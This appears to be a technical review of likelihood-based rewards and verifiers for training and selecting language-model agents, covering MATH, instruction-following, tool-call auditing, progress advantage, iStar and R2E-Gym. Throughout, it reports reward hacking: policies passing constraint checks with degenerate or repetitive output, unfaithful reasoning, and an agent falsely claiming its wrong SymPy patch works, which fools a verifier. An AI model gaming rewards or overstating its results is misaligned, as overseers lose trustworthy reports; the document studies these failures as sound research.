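Results on six-token answers may not hold for a proof or an email. Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared the rewards on four datasets. MATH, with about 7,000 training problems, and DeepScaleR, with about 39,000, have short answers that a program can check. Alpaca (general instructions) and NuminaProof (mathematical proofs) each have about 50,000 training examples, mostly with long answers and no checker.

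Let p₁ to pₙ be the probabilities of the n tokens in the reference answer, each given the question, the reasoning and the answer's earlier tokens. The main rewards are:

probability = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

average probability = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

log-probability = ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ

The researchers trained a Llama model and a Qwen model, each with about 3 billion parameters. The table shows the Qwen results on one dataset of each kind. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model to write the reference answer without reasoning. *Perplexity* is the exponential of the negative average log-probability per token. It falls as the model assigns more probability to the reference answers, and its minimum is 1.

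| Training | MATH accuracy, likeliest answer | MATH accuracy, sampled answer | MATH perplexity | Proof perplexity | Reasoning tokens on proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 16.6% | 8.92 | 3.27 | 226 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 55.9% | 55.4% | 8.25 | – | – |
| Probability | 56.5% | 53.3% | 5.85 | 3.27 | 225 |
| Average probability | 57.4% | 47.3% | 1.97 | 2.78 | 10 |
| Log-probability | 56.8% | 44.2% | 1.55 | 2.77 | 5 |
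| Supervised fine-tuning | 18.3% | 12.0% | 1.99 | 2.77 | 5 |

On MATH, all the rewards did about equally well when the model chose the most likely token at every step. When it sampled answers from its own probabilities, the log-probability reward did 11 points worse than the right-or-wrong reward. The logarithm heavily penalizes a policy for giving the correct answer almost no chance. Lowering that chance from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduces a probability reward by less than 0.01 but a log-probability reward by 4.6, so the policy learns to keep some probability on every plausible answer. If it puts 50 percent on the correct answer and spreads the rest over many others, its most likely answer is correct, but a sampled answer is wrong half the time.

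The model learned nothing from the plain probability reward on the proofs. Suppose better reasoning raises the probability of every token in a 200-token answer from 0.5 to 0.6. The probability of the whole answer rises from about 10⁻⁶⁰ to 10⁻⁴⁴, but both numbers are so close to zero that the reward barely changes. The log-probability rises from −139 to −102, a clear improvement that training can reinforce.

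The average probability also changes noticeably in this example, from 0.5 to 0.6. Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude that only log-probability rewards perform well in every setting, but average probability did nearly as well. Its perplexity was within about 0.01 of log-probability's on the proofs and within 0.03 on Alpaca, and it did better on sampled MATH answers.

The test on long answers also favours log-probability, because perplexity is calculated from the same quantity that this reward maximizes. The models' proofs were not graded, so the experiment doesn't show whether they became more valid.

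Piao and Park (2026), in *GeneralThinker*, measured accuracy instead. They trained the same model on the same data with a right-or-wrong reward and with a log-probability reward. Both rewards led to 31.5 percent accuracy on mathematics and science. On general benchmarks, accuracy was 36.4 percent with the log-probability reward and 34.6 percent with the right-or-wrong reward. This supports using log-probability for questions with a definite final answer, but it isn't evidence that log-probability works for proofs or emails.

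### When the reasoning disappears

The last column of the table shows a different problem, which is that the policy almost stopped reasoning before it wrote a proof when the reward was log-probability or average probability. Only five to ten tokens remained, including formatting, so training had in effect become supervised fine-tuning, with nearly the same perplexity. On the short-answer datasets, reasoning under the log-probability reward shrank early in training and then recovered.

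Kwiatkowski and colleagues looked for the cause in the untrained models. They generated 1,000 pieces of reasoning for each of 100 questions and found that, for a given question, longer reasoning tended to go with a lower log-probability for the reference answer. The easiest way for a model to improve early in training was therefore to write shorter reasoning.

Penalizing either short reasoning or divergence from the original model preserved the reasoning but made the reference answers less probable. When the researchers first trained the model to write reference answers after its own reasoning, the reasoning settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but the results only matched supervised fine-tuning. They note that an earlier study eventually outperformed supervised fine-tuning with about ten times as much training, so reasoning may just need much more training before it helps with long answers.

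This makes such rewards less useful for choosing strategies. Suppose the software company's reference answer is an email that once kept a similar customer from leaving. If that email is most probable when the agent writes no plan, the reward is little help in choosing the best plan. An equally effective email with different wording would also receive little reward.

Zhou and colleagues also object that log-probability can teach the policy to give the reference answer even after bad reasoning. Training on either probability or log-probability reinforces good reasoning, but it also makes the reference answer more probable after whatever reasoning the policy has just written. With plain probability, this second effect is proportional to the answer's current probability, so it is weak after bad reasoning, whereas log-probability gives it the same weight after any reasoning. If the policy argues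 that seven apples are left and the reference answer is six, training on log-probability teaches it to write "six" after an argument for seven. The policy's stated reasoning could then become a poor guide to its answers, and accuracy scores would not necessarily reveal this.

### Rewarding a response for its own likelihood

Many tasks have no reference answer. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) rewarded the likelihood of the response itself in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*.

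They worked with requests that come with constraints, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. A program can check the constraints, but not whether the response answers the request. Training on the check alone therefore produced models that met more constraints and gave worse answers. When asked to explain a Python function without repeating any word more than five times, the trained model passed the check by responding only "config".

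Bayes' rule suggests what the check leaves out. For a given request and set of constraints,

P(response | request, constraints) ∝ P(constraints met | response, request) × P(response | request)

The program covers the first factor on the right. To cover the second, Yoon and colleagues added a bonus based on the original model's probabilities for the response, given the request without its constraints:

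reward = share of constraints met + 0.1 × exp(average log-probability per token)

A response that met no constraint got no bonus. The table shows the results for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. GPT-5.6 Sol rated quality from 1 to 10.

| Training reward | Constraint score | Quality | Average log-probability | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.2 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
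| Constraint check only | 41.4 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Check plus likelihood bonus | 36.8 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| Check plus bounded bonus | 28.8 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

With the likelihood bonus, responses became much more probable and much longer, while their quality fell by half. The policy had learned to repeat itself, and the share of distinct two-token sequences fell from 0.713 to 0.177. Once a phrase has appeared several times, a language model assigns a high probability to repeating it, so each repetition raises the average probability.

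Adding predictable text to a response can raise its average log-probability even if the original tokens don't improve. Suppose a response has 485 tokens with an average log-probability of −1.50. Appending 1,192 tokens with an average of −0.35 (a probability of about 0.7 each) brings the overall average to −0.68. Dividing by length removes the advantage that summed log-probability gives short texts, but it favors long texts with predictable endings.

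The bonus is small. An average of −1.50 earns about 0.02 and an average of −0.68 about 0.05, while meeting all the constraints earns 1. But training compares responses to the same request, and when they all meet the same share of constraints, their rewards differ only by the bonus.

The researchers' remedy, CALIF, keeps likelihood within a range instead of maximizing it. Before training, the original model answers each request once with the constraints and once without them. The average log-probability of each answer, given the request alone, sets one end of the range. The constrained answer usually has the lower value. CALIF then treats a new response as follows:

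- Below the range, the response keeps its reward for meeting constraints but gets no bonus.
- Within the range, it gets a fixed bonus of 0.1 if it meets at least one constraint.
- Above the range, its whole reward is zero, even if it meets every constraint.

Without the lower limit, quality fell to 2.16, the same as with the constraint check alone. Without the upper limit, responses grew to 780 tokens and quality fell to 3.51. A KL penalty was a poor substitute because, when it was strong enough to preserve the original quality, the constraint score was only 23.0.

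Across five model setups, CALIF raised the average constraint score from 27.0 to 34.6, while quality stayed about the same (4.51 before, 4.59 after). Training on the check alone raised the constraint score to 44.9 but lowered quality to 2.96. CALIF therefore avoided the drop in quality but achieved less than half the gain in constraint-following.

The range depends on two unchecked answers, so it is a much weaker anchor than a known correct answer. It also penalizes a good response that is more predictable than the original model's unconstrained one. In principle, a policy could mix repetition with unusual words to stay within the range. There is no sign of this in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, where the share of distinct two-token sequences was 0.698, close to the original 0.713.

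### Auditing tool calls with a second model

An unanchored likelihood may still be useful if nobody trains the policy to raise it. Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026), in *Proxy Confidence*, use one to flag tool calls that are probably wrong. Many agents run on commercial models that hide their token probabilities. A smaller open model therefore reads the same conversation, tool descriptions and proposed call, and calculates its own probabilities. The study tests four scores:

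- *Call likelihood* is the log-probability of the values that the agent filled in, such as a date or an account number.
- *Request-adjusted likelihood* subtracts the log-probability that the same values would have if the user's request were missing.
- The *verdict* is the probability of "Yes" when a prompt asks whether the call is correct.
- *Tool competition* tests whether the second model prefers the agent's chosen tool to similar ones.

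The table shows how often each of the first three scores ranks a random correct action above a random wrong one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The second model is Qwen3-32B, and the last column uses the confidence the agent states when asked. A dash means the study does not report the score for that benchmark.

| Benchmark | Call likelihood | Request-adjusted | Verdict | Agent's stated confidence |
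|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (long tasks in simulated apps) | – | – | 0.894 | 0.788 |
| NESTFUL (calls that use earlier results) | 0.643 | 0.554 | 0.594 | 0.620 |
| BFCL v3 (short structured calls) | 0.549 | 0.714 | 0.711 | 0.636 |
| Calls with a required value withheld | 0.573 | – | 0.517 | 0.528 |

The verdict works best when the whole action is wrong, while the likelihood scores are better at catching a wrong value in an otherwise sensible call. When the likely mistake was choosing the wrong tool, tool competition scored 0.681 and the verdict 0.592. Call likelihood worked about as well with a 14-billion-parameter model as with the larger one, but the verdict was often worse with the smaller model.

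Agreement among samples, which Reasoning via Planning used, does poorly on some modern agents because they rarely change their answer. Two of the agents produced the same call in about 95 percent of repeated attempts. On those two, agreement scored 0.57 to 0.62, while the likelihood scores were 0.72 to 0.77.

Call likelihood can also favor the wrong call. Suppose the customer's exports failed two months ago, but the agent searches the logs using the tool's default period, the last seven days. The second model might give the default a probability of 0.60 and the correct period 0.05, because most searches use the default. Their log-probabilities are −0.5 and −3.0, so the wrong call scores higher.

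The request-adjusted score is meant to correct for this. If the probabilities without the customer's message are 0.70 for the default and 0.001 for the correct period, the adjusted scores are −0.2 and 3.9, so the correct call scores higher. The score compares one model's probabilities in two contexts, unlike the log-probability ratio between two versions of a model. On NESTFUL, however, the adjusted score did worse than plain call likelihood.

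Zhao and colleagues warn that where the fluent call tends to be wrong, a higher likelihood is evidence of an error. A builder needs some labelled calls from each setting to find out whether a higher score indicates a correct or an incorrect call. With the direction corrected, averaging a call's ranks by verdict and by call likelihood was never more than 0.019 below the best available score across six settings. Using only one of the two fell short by up to 0.165 or 0.180, depending on the score. None of these scores can detect an error whose evidence lies outside the conversation and the tool descriptions.

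The study also gave an agent the combined score along with each tool result. On 193 command-line tasks, success rose from 39.9 to 51.8 percent. A random number in place of the score gave 44.0 percent, so the score itself was useful. On 417 AppWorld tasks, success rose from 59.5 to 73.1 percent, but a random number gave 72.7 percent. Failed steps in AppWorld usually produce an error message that the agent can already read. In a set of published command-line runs, about half of the wrong steps produced normal-looking output with no error message, which left more errors for the second model to catch.

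## Progress advantage: scoring agent steps with two versions of one model

Oh and colleagues score a step by how much more probable reinforcement learning made it, measured as the log ratio of its probabilities under the model after and before training. They call this score *progress advantage*. Computing it requires no preference labels or answer key and takes only one pass over the trajectory with each version of the model.

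It isn't obvious that a change in probability should measure quality. The argument that it does begins with the KL penalty.

### How a policy encodes a reward

For any prompt, the policy that strikes the best balance between expected reward and the KL penalty has a known form:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Here π_ref is the reference policy, r(y) is the reward of response y, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward back:

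r(y) = β × log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β × log Z

The last term is the same for every response to the prompt, so β times the log-probability ratio ranks responses in the same order as the reward does.

Suppose β is 1, and the reference policy writes plan A 20 percent of the time and plan B, the apology with a discount, 80 percent of the time. Their rewards are 2.0 and 0.8. After ideal training, the policy writes plan A 45 percent of the time and plan B 55 percent. Plan B is still more probable because it started with a much higher probability. But the log-probability ratios are 0.82 for plan A and −0.38 for plan B, so they differ by 1.2, the same as the rewards.

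Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, put this ratio into the Bradley–Terry formula. The term with Z cancels, because both responses answer the same prompt:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β × log(π(A) / π_ref(A)) − β × log(π(B) / π_ref(B)))

In the example this is σ(1.2), or 0.77, the same probability that a separate reward model with these scores would give. A language model paired with its reference policy is therefore a preference model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it as one by adjusting the policy to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under this formula. DPO uses no separate reward model and does no sampling during training.

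The loss depends only on the gap between the two ratios, so it can fall even when the chosen response becomes less likely. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses both start at a probability of 0.20. If training lowers the chosen one to 0.10 and the rejected one to 0.02, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.18. The other 0.28 of probability has moved to responses that no rater compared. Lambert calls this preference displacement and suggests it as one possible reason why methods that sample new responses during training tend to do slightly better than DPO.

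### When the surroundings respond unpredictably

So far the ratio has scored whole responses. To score single steps, it has to say something about each part of a response. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, worked this out for individual tokens. Let the *value* of a point in the text be the total reward that the policy can expect from there on, minus the KL penalties still to come. Then, for an optimal policy,

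β × log-probability ratio of a token = its reward + value after it − value before it

When we add this up over a response, nearly all the values cancel, because the value after one token is the value before the next. The sum is the total reward minus the starting value, and the starting value is the same for every response to the prompt.

The cancellation works because a token fully determines what comes next when a model is only writing text. An agent's surroundings are less obliging. A search of the export logs might return the record of the fault, or it might time out. The "value after" is then an average over everything that could happen, while the next step starts from whatever did happen. Oh and colleagues show that the leftover differences no longer cancel. Their formula can be rearranged as follows:

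total reward = value at the start + sum of (β × log-probability ratios) + luck

Luck is the sum, over all steps, of how much better the situation turned out than expected. Suppose both versions of the model are certain to search the logs, so the ratio is 0. Half the time the search finds the fault and the task earns a reward of 1, and half the time it times out and the task earns 0, so the value at the start is 0.5. Luck is +0.5 in the first case and −0.5 in the second, but the ratios add up to 0 in both, so their sum doesn't distinguish the success from the failure.

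Oh and colleagues' answer, published in June 2026, is to stop treating the ratio as a reward. They treat it as an *advantage*, the amount by which an action beats what the policy can expect on average at that point:

advantage = Q − V = β × log(π*(action) / π_ref(action))

Q is the expected total from taking the action, and V is the value of the current point. The proof repeats the earlier algebra with Q in place of the reward. At each point, the best policy multiplies the reference probability of an action by exp(Q/β) and divides by Z. V equals β × log Z. The proof still holds when the environment responds randomly, because Q averages over the environment's possible responses.

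In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues had already equated the ratio with the advantage for predictable environments. The newer theorem shows that the ratio can still be interpreted as the advantage in unpredictable environments, although it can no longer be interpreted as the reward.

An advantage scores a decision by what the agent could have expected at the time, so it is useful to a manager who wants to know whether the agent behaves sensibly. It is less suited to best-of-n, because a company choosing among finished attempts wants the one that worked, even if it worked by luck.

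### A worked example

Here are three steps from different points in the customer case, with natural logarithms and β left out:

| Step | Probability before training | Probability after training | Log-probability after | Log-probability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the export logs | 0.10 | 0.30 | −1.20 | 1.10 |
| Thank the customer for waiting | 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.11 | 0 |
| Offer a discount | 0.60 | 0.30 | −1.20 | −0.69 |

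Raw likelihood ranks thanking the customer first and the other two steps equal last. The ratio ranks the log search first. It also separates the search from the discount, which are equally likely after training, because training made the search more likely and the discount less likely.

In practice, a step consists of many tokens and a trajectory of many steps, so a builder has to combine token scores into step scores, then step scores into a trajectory score. Suppose the steps of one trajectory score 0.9, 0.6 and −0.6, and those of another score 0.2 each. The first trajectory ranks higher by its average (0.3 against 0.2) and by its best step, but lower by its worst step and by its last one. The theorem does not determine which rule to use.

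### Choosing among eight attempts

Oh and colleagues ran two small open models, Gemma 4 (4 billion parameters) and Qwen3.5 (9 billion), eight times on each task in four benchmarks. BFCL tests sequences of tool calls, WebShop is a simulated online shop, and AgentDojo covers office chores such as email and banking. In the airline part of τ²-bench, the agent deals with a simulated customer under the airline's rules.

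They compared progress advantage with six other ways of picking an attempt. Three were trained reward models: WildReward, which learned from conversations with users, and two sizes of ThinkPRM, which checks reasoning step by step. The other three used the agent's own probabilities to measure its confidence. The table gives success rates in percent. "Greedy" is a single attempt in which the model always takes its most probable token, and "best rival" is the best of the six other methods in that row.

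| Benchmark (tasks) | Model | Average attempt | Greedy | Best rival | Progress advantage | At least one of 8 succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (200) | Gemma 4 | 17.5 | 19.0 | 20.0 | 19.0 | 22.0 |
| BFCL (200) | Qwen3.5 | 38.5 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 48.0 |
| WebShop (100) | Gemma 4 | 41.6 | 32.0 | 43.0 | 45.0 | 53.0 |
| WebShop (100) | Qwen3.5 | 26.4 | 21.0 | 33.0 | 42.0 | 49.0 |
| AgentDojo (97) | Gemma 4 | 38.8 | 48.5 | 44.3 | 43.3 | 48.5 |
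| AgentDojo (97) | Qwen3.5 | 89.0 | 94.8 | 88.7 | 91.8 | 94.8 |
| Airline (50) | Gemma 4 | 34.5 | 34.0 | 36.0 | 48.0 | 58.0 |
| Airline (50) | Qwen3.5 | 64.8 | 60.0 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 78.0 |

Averaged over the four benchmarks, progress advantage scored 38.8 percent with Gemma and 62.1 percent with Qwen, compared with 33.6 and 55.8 percent for the best competing method on each model. But the gains come from WebShop and the airline tasks. On BFCL the method did no better than a single greedy attempt, and on AgentDojo it did worse, while using eight times the compute. Choosing among attempts can help only when they differ and some are better than the greedy one.

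### Predicting and locating failure

The same score can flag trajectories that probably failed. Oh and colleagues measured how often a random successful trajectory scored above a random failed one; guessing would give 0.5. On the airline tasks, the result for progress advantage was between 0.72 and 0.87 across four agent models, compared with 0.52 to 0.73 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 prompted to judge the trajectories. On a set of retail tasks, the Claude judge did much better than progress advantage for three of the four models, with 0.85 to 0.90 against 0.68 to 0.72.

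The airline figures are uncertain. The agent Qwen3-14B solved only 12 percent of the 50 tasks, so its score is based on six successes. The 95 percent interval for that score runs from 0.44 to 0.96, which includes the score expected from guessing. Oh and colleagues do not claim a statistically significant improvement in general.

The two models don't have to be versions of the agent. The Gemma pair reached 0.75 and 0.73 on airline trajectories from two Qwen agents. A pair of open models could therefore score an agent whose own probabilities are hidden.

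Locating the decisive error in a failed run is harder. On Who & When, a set of 184 failed runs by teams of agents, the method picks the step with the lowest score. On one of the benchmark's two parts, it was nearly as accurate as AgenTracer, a model trained for this task. Accuracy was low for all the methods.

Comparing the two models predicts failure better than using either one alone, though each provides most of the signal by itself. Over eight tests, the ratio averaged 0.732, compared with 0.679 for the trained model's log-probability alone and 0.695 for the reference model's.

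### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies to a policy that has fully maximized its training objective. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check this for a published model. Real training runs stop well before reaching that maximum.

Many runs also clip each update instead of using a KL penalty, so there is no gain from moving a token's probability outside a range of, say, 0.8 to 1.2 times its previous value. Oh and colleagues argue that clipping has the same effect as the penalty because it keeps the KL divergence small. This seems to hold for one update but not for a whole run, because the limit applies to each update separately and hundreds of small changes add up. If no probability could rise above 1.2 times its value under the reference policy, no log-probability ratio could exceed 0.18, but the log search in the table scored 1.10. A small KL divergence also doesn't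 make a policy optimal.

Choosing the reference policy is a more practical problem. It should be the model from which reinforcement learning began, but developers rarely release that model. For most of the models, Oh and colleagues used the published base model, which has had no instruction training. The ratio then reflects everything the model learned after that stage, including the format of a tool call. In one of their examples, the ratio gave positive scores to correct tool calls that had a low raw likelihood. Those scores could mean that training improved the model's decisions about when to call a tool, or only that it taught the model the format.

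To test how much a wrong reference hurts results, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model themselves on two puzzle games, then picked one of 128 attempts for each of 64 starting positions. In Sokoban, a box-pushing game where every move has a fixed result, the true reference led to a successful attempt every time. Using the base model as the reference instead beat a random pick by only 4.1 points. A blend of the base and final weights recovered about 60 percent of the difference, although similar blending mostly made results worse on the airline tasks.

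In the other game, FrozenLake, a move goes as intended only 80 percent of the time. All three references gave a similar improvement there but fell far short of a perfect choice. This is expected from the theorem, since an advantage leaves out luck.

### How much the choice of rule flatters the results

The headline results use whichever of 25 combination rules scored best for each benchmark and model, so some of the gain must be luck. Suppose a rule picks attempts at random on 50 tasks, where its pick is as likely to succeed as to fail on 20 tasks and the outcome is fixed on the other 30. Its success rate has a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. The best of 25 such rules, if they were independent, would be expected to score nearly 9 points above the average attempt. The real rules overlap a good deal, so the gain from luck should be smaller, but Qwen's airline gain over the average attempt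 was only 7.2 points.

Oh and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with one fixed rule for each use. For choosing among attempts, progress advantage still had the best average rank of eight methods, though that rank worsened from 1.50 to 2.44. For predicting failure, its average rank worsened from 1.62 to 3.75, behind the Claude judge. This test still slightly favours progress advantage, because they chose the fixed rules by their results on the same benchmarks. The paper's text and table also give different fixed rules for choosing among attempts. A builder would need some labelled trajectories to pick a rule before relying on the score.

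### Which reward the ratio recovers

Even if all the assumptions held, the ratio would inherit any flaw in the training reward, such as a bias toward confident emails. If that reward didn't account for keeping customers, the score wouldn't measure what the software company cares about most.

Selection seems to work better when the training reward matches the task more closely. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 agent on WebShop, the average attempt succeeded 31 percent of the time, and attempts selected using the published pair of models succeeded 35 percent of the time. When Oh and colleagues trained the model on WebShop's own reward and scored the attempts with that version, the success rate rose to 38 percent. This further gain of three tasks in 100 is only weak evidence.

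*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how training assigns credit to individual steps, counts such ratios among "predictive or model-relative proxies". To show that a step caused a success, a researcher would have to restore the exact situation before it, try both the step and an alternative, and compare the results. Few of the situations in which agents work allow this, though Sokoban does, and a sandboxed copy of the company's export system would too.

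### iStar: learning step scores while the agent trains

Progress advantage derives a reward from training that has already finished. The ratio can also guide new training. *Direct on-policy distillation*, from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026), uses the ratio from one pair of models as a reward for another model. iStar trains an agent and its step scorer together.

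Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, wanted to train agents for tasks where the only feedback comes at the end. The lead authors are the same as for EPO, the method that suggests negotiation strategies. Each round of iStar goes as follows:

1. The agent attempts a task eight times.
2. A program or a model judges each attempt, and the method pairs better attempts with worse ones.
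3. A second language model, the scorer, trains on these pairs with the DPO loss. The reference policy is the agent as it was when it made the attempts.
4. Each step gets a score of β × log(scorer's probability / agent's probability), with β set to 0.05.
5. The agent trains on the sum of two numbers, one for how its attempt compares with the other seven and one for how the step's score compares with all the steps in the group.

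The scorer receives no labels for single steps. If the agent tends to search the logs in successful attempts but not in failed ones, training can lower the scorer's loss by making the search more probable, which gives the search a positive score. A step that occurs in the same context in both attempts of a pair cancels out of the loss.

Liu and colleagues prove that this loss corresponds to a Bradley–Terry model in which a trajectory's score is the sum of its step scores. But a comparison of two trajectories constrains only the sums. If two steps total 1.2, scores of 1.0 and 0.2 fit the comparison as well as 0.2 and 1.0, so the scorer must learn from other pairs which step deserved the credit. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) raises a similar concern about a related method that trains a scorer on complete responses and then uses it on unfinished ones. The proof also builds on work about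 text generation, so the problem of luck applies here too. When a search times out, the scorer may assign the penalty to whatever the agent did next.

The results are still good. The table shows success rates for 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, averaged over three training runs. RLOO is a standard algorithm that rewards only the final outcome, and iStar adds step scores to RLOO. GiGPO, the strongest earlier method on WebShop, compares steps that agents took from identical situations.

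| Training | WebShop | Sokoban with images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5% | 14.1% |
| RLOO | 77.4% | 86.3% |
| GiGPO | 84.1% | 85.9% |
| RLOO with iStar | 86.5% | 91.7% |

On WebShop, iStar's lead over GiGPO is smaller than the variation between runs, but in Sokoban it is larger. iStar also matched plain RLOO's final score on WebShop in about half the training steps.

iStar can be used for open conversation, but GiGPO can't, because identical situations hardly ever recur there. Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on SOTOPIA's social scenarios and report that iStar improved goal completion on the hard ones by 14 percent when the model talked to itself and by 48 percent when it talked to GPT-4o. These percentages are wrong. On a ten-point scale, the scores rose from 7.92 to 8.06 in self-chat and from 6.68 to 7.16 with GPT-4o, or about 2 and 7 percent.

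### Whether an agent could hack iStar's scores

Liu and colleagues present iStar partly as a remedy for reward hacking, but their evidence for this is indirect. In one experiment, they added the step scores to the outcome reward before comparing attempts, instead of comparing the two separately. This merged version had a success rate of 81.3 percent on WebShop, compared with 89.1 percent for the full method and 76.6 percent for outcome rewards alone. They conclude that final success has to limit the credit for single steps, or the agent will exploit the step scores. However, the experiment covers only one training run per variant and doesn't show the agent exploiting the step scores, and the merged version still did better than training without them.

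The full method doesn't strictly tie credit to success either. If four of eight attempts succeed, each failed attempt gets −1 for its outcome. A step in a failed attempt that scores 1.5 standard deviations above the average gets +1.5, for a total of +0.5, so the agent learns to take that step more often. This is partly intended, because failed attempts contain good steps, but it also means that a step can earn reward only because the scorer rates it highly. Behavioral Self-Rewarding, the method for fixing software bugs, avoids this by capping its adjustments so that no failed attempt can rank above a successful one.

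iStar is protected because its scorer keeps learning. Suppose the agent discovers that opening many product pages scores well and starts doing so in every attempt. Both attempts in each new pair will then show the habit, so it will stop predicting which one wins, and training will no longer teach the scorer to favour it. In the training curves, step scores and task success rose together and attempts became shorter, which fits this account.

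This correction depends on judging the outcome of each attempt correctly. WebShop checks the purchase with a program, and Sokoban checks where the boxes are. In SOTOPIA, only a model judges whether the agent reached its goal, so the scorer would also learn that model's errors. Liu and colleagues trained on goal completion and report no other dimension, so an agent that reached its goal by damaging the relationship would count as a success.

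## R2E-Gym: choosing among coding agents' attempts

Fixing a software bug suits selection better than most agent tasks do, because every attempt can start from a fresh copy of the code. If the export fault lies in the company's own software, the agent can try to fix it 26 times, but the company then has to choose which fix to release. In a benchmark, hidden tests show afterwards whether the choice was right, but the verifier that makes the choice has no access to them.

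In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of verifier on the 500 bugs of SWE-bench Verified. Their 32-billion-parameter agent fixed 34.4 percent of the bugs with a single attempt. At least one of 26 attempts was correct for 64.4 percent of the bugs, so a perfect verifier would have nearly doubled the success rate.

### Running tests and reading trajectories

The *test-running verifier* uses a second agent that looks at the project's existing tests and writes ten new ones meant to reproduce the bug. The verifier discards every patch (a proposed code change) that does worse than the best patches on the existing tests. It then counts how many of the new tests each remaining patch passes.

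The *trajectory-reading verifier* runs nothing. A 14-billion-parameter model receives the bug report, the trajectory and the final patch, and answers YES or NO:

reading score = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

If the model gives YES a probability of 0.6 and NO a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. This is a trained version of the "Yes" score in Reasoning via Planning. Jain and colleagues trained the model on 5,700 trajectories, half successful and half failed. Because the model learns from individually labelled attempts rather than pairs, its score estimates the chance of success and has no arbitrary constant, unlike a Bradley–Terry score.

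The test-running verifier often can't separate the leading patches. For most bugs, fewer than one in five of the generated tests distinguished the best correct patch from the best incorrect one. Many tests didn't reproduce the bug, or failed even on a correct fix. A few, up to 10 percent for some bugs, were "toxic", meaning that an incorrect patch passed them and no correct patch did.

The hybrid verifier keeps only the n patches with the highest reading scores and ranks those by

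hybrid score = number of new tests passed + reading score

Suppose n is 2. Patch A has a reading score of 0.9 and passes seven tests, patch B has 0.6 and passes eight, and patch C has 0.1 and passes all ten. The filter removes C, and B beats A by 8.6 to 7.9. If A had also passed eight tests, it would have won by 8.9 to 8.6. Since the reading score never exceeds 1, it only breaks ties after the filter.

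| How the system chooses | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| Single attempt | 34.4% |
| Reading verifier, 26 attempts | 42.8% |
| Test-running verifier, 26 attempts | 43.7% |
| Hybrid, 16 attempts | 49.4% |
| Hybrid, 26 attempts | 51.0% |
| Perfect choice, 26 attempts | 64.4% |

Each verifier alone levelled off quickly as the number of attempts grew, and recovered less than a third of the gap between a single attempt and a perfect choice. The hybrid recovered more than half, probably because the two verifiers make different mistakes. A confident summary doesn't help a patch pass a test, and a toxic test doesn't affect the reading score. The filter contributed little. Without it, the hybrid fixed 49.8 percent of the bugs, six fewer than with it.

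More tests can also be a better use of compute than more attempts. In one comparison, five extra attempts raised the hybrid's result from 47.6 to 48.4 percent, while five extra runs of the testing agent raised it to 49.3 percent.

The reading verifier may have levelled off partly because it had too little training data. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained similar verifiers on different amounts of data. Verifiers trained on fewer than 5,000 trajectories sometimes chose worse as the pool of attempts grew, a familiar pattern in best-of-n selection, while those trained on more than 20,000 generally kept improving.

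### What the reading verifier relies on

To find out which parts of a trajectory matter, Jain and colleagues trained further reading verifiers with some parts missing.

| What the verifier reads | Correct verdicts | Bugs fixed, 26 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Patch and full trajectory | 71.8% | 42.8% |
| Trajectory without the agent's thoughts | 68.8% | 41.4% |
| Patch only | 68.0% | 37.6% |

The verifier chose much better when it could read how the agent produced the patch as well as the patch itself, even though only the patch determines whether the bug is fixed. Jain and colleagues conclude that the verifier relies heavily on features such as the agent's thoughts. The table supports a weaker claim, since removing the thoughts lowered performance by only 1.4 points, or seven bugs, and most of the 5.2-point loss came from also removing the actions and their results. Those results may be good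 evidence because they include the output of code that the agent ran.

The stronger sign that the verifier relies on the agent's thoughts comes from an attempt to fix a bug in SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. A function for checking maps between algebraic groups was failing. The agent changed how the function computed inverses and ran its own script, which reported success on two groups. It then listed its achievements, including "Ensured edge cases are handled", and submitted the patch. The verifier answered YES even though the patch was wrong.

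Jain and colleagues measured the model's attention to each stretch of the trajectory while it produced that answer. Attention weights determine how strongly a language model draws on each earlier token. The two stretches with the highest average attention were the list of achievements and a message that began "Great! The fix works." The next two were another confident summary and the output of the agent's own script, which left the code change outside the top four.

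This is one example, and a high attention weight doesn't prove that a passage changed the verdict. A more direct test would be to replace the confident summary with a neutral one, leave the patch unchanged and see whether the score drops. Still, the mistake could arise because agents that had fixed the bug probably wrote such summaries more often in the training data than agents that hadn't, which made the summaries useful but imperfect evidence.

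### From choosing attempts to training on the score

When a verifier only chooses among finished attempts, the agent has no incentive to sound confident. It would have one if the reading score became a training reward. Among attempts with the same faulty patch, the one with the most confident summary would get the highest reward, so training would make such summaries more common. This is an inference from the SymPy case, because Jain and colleagues used their verifier only for selection.

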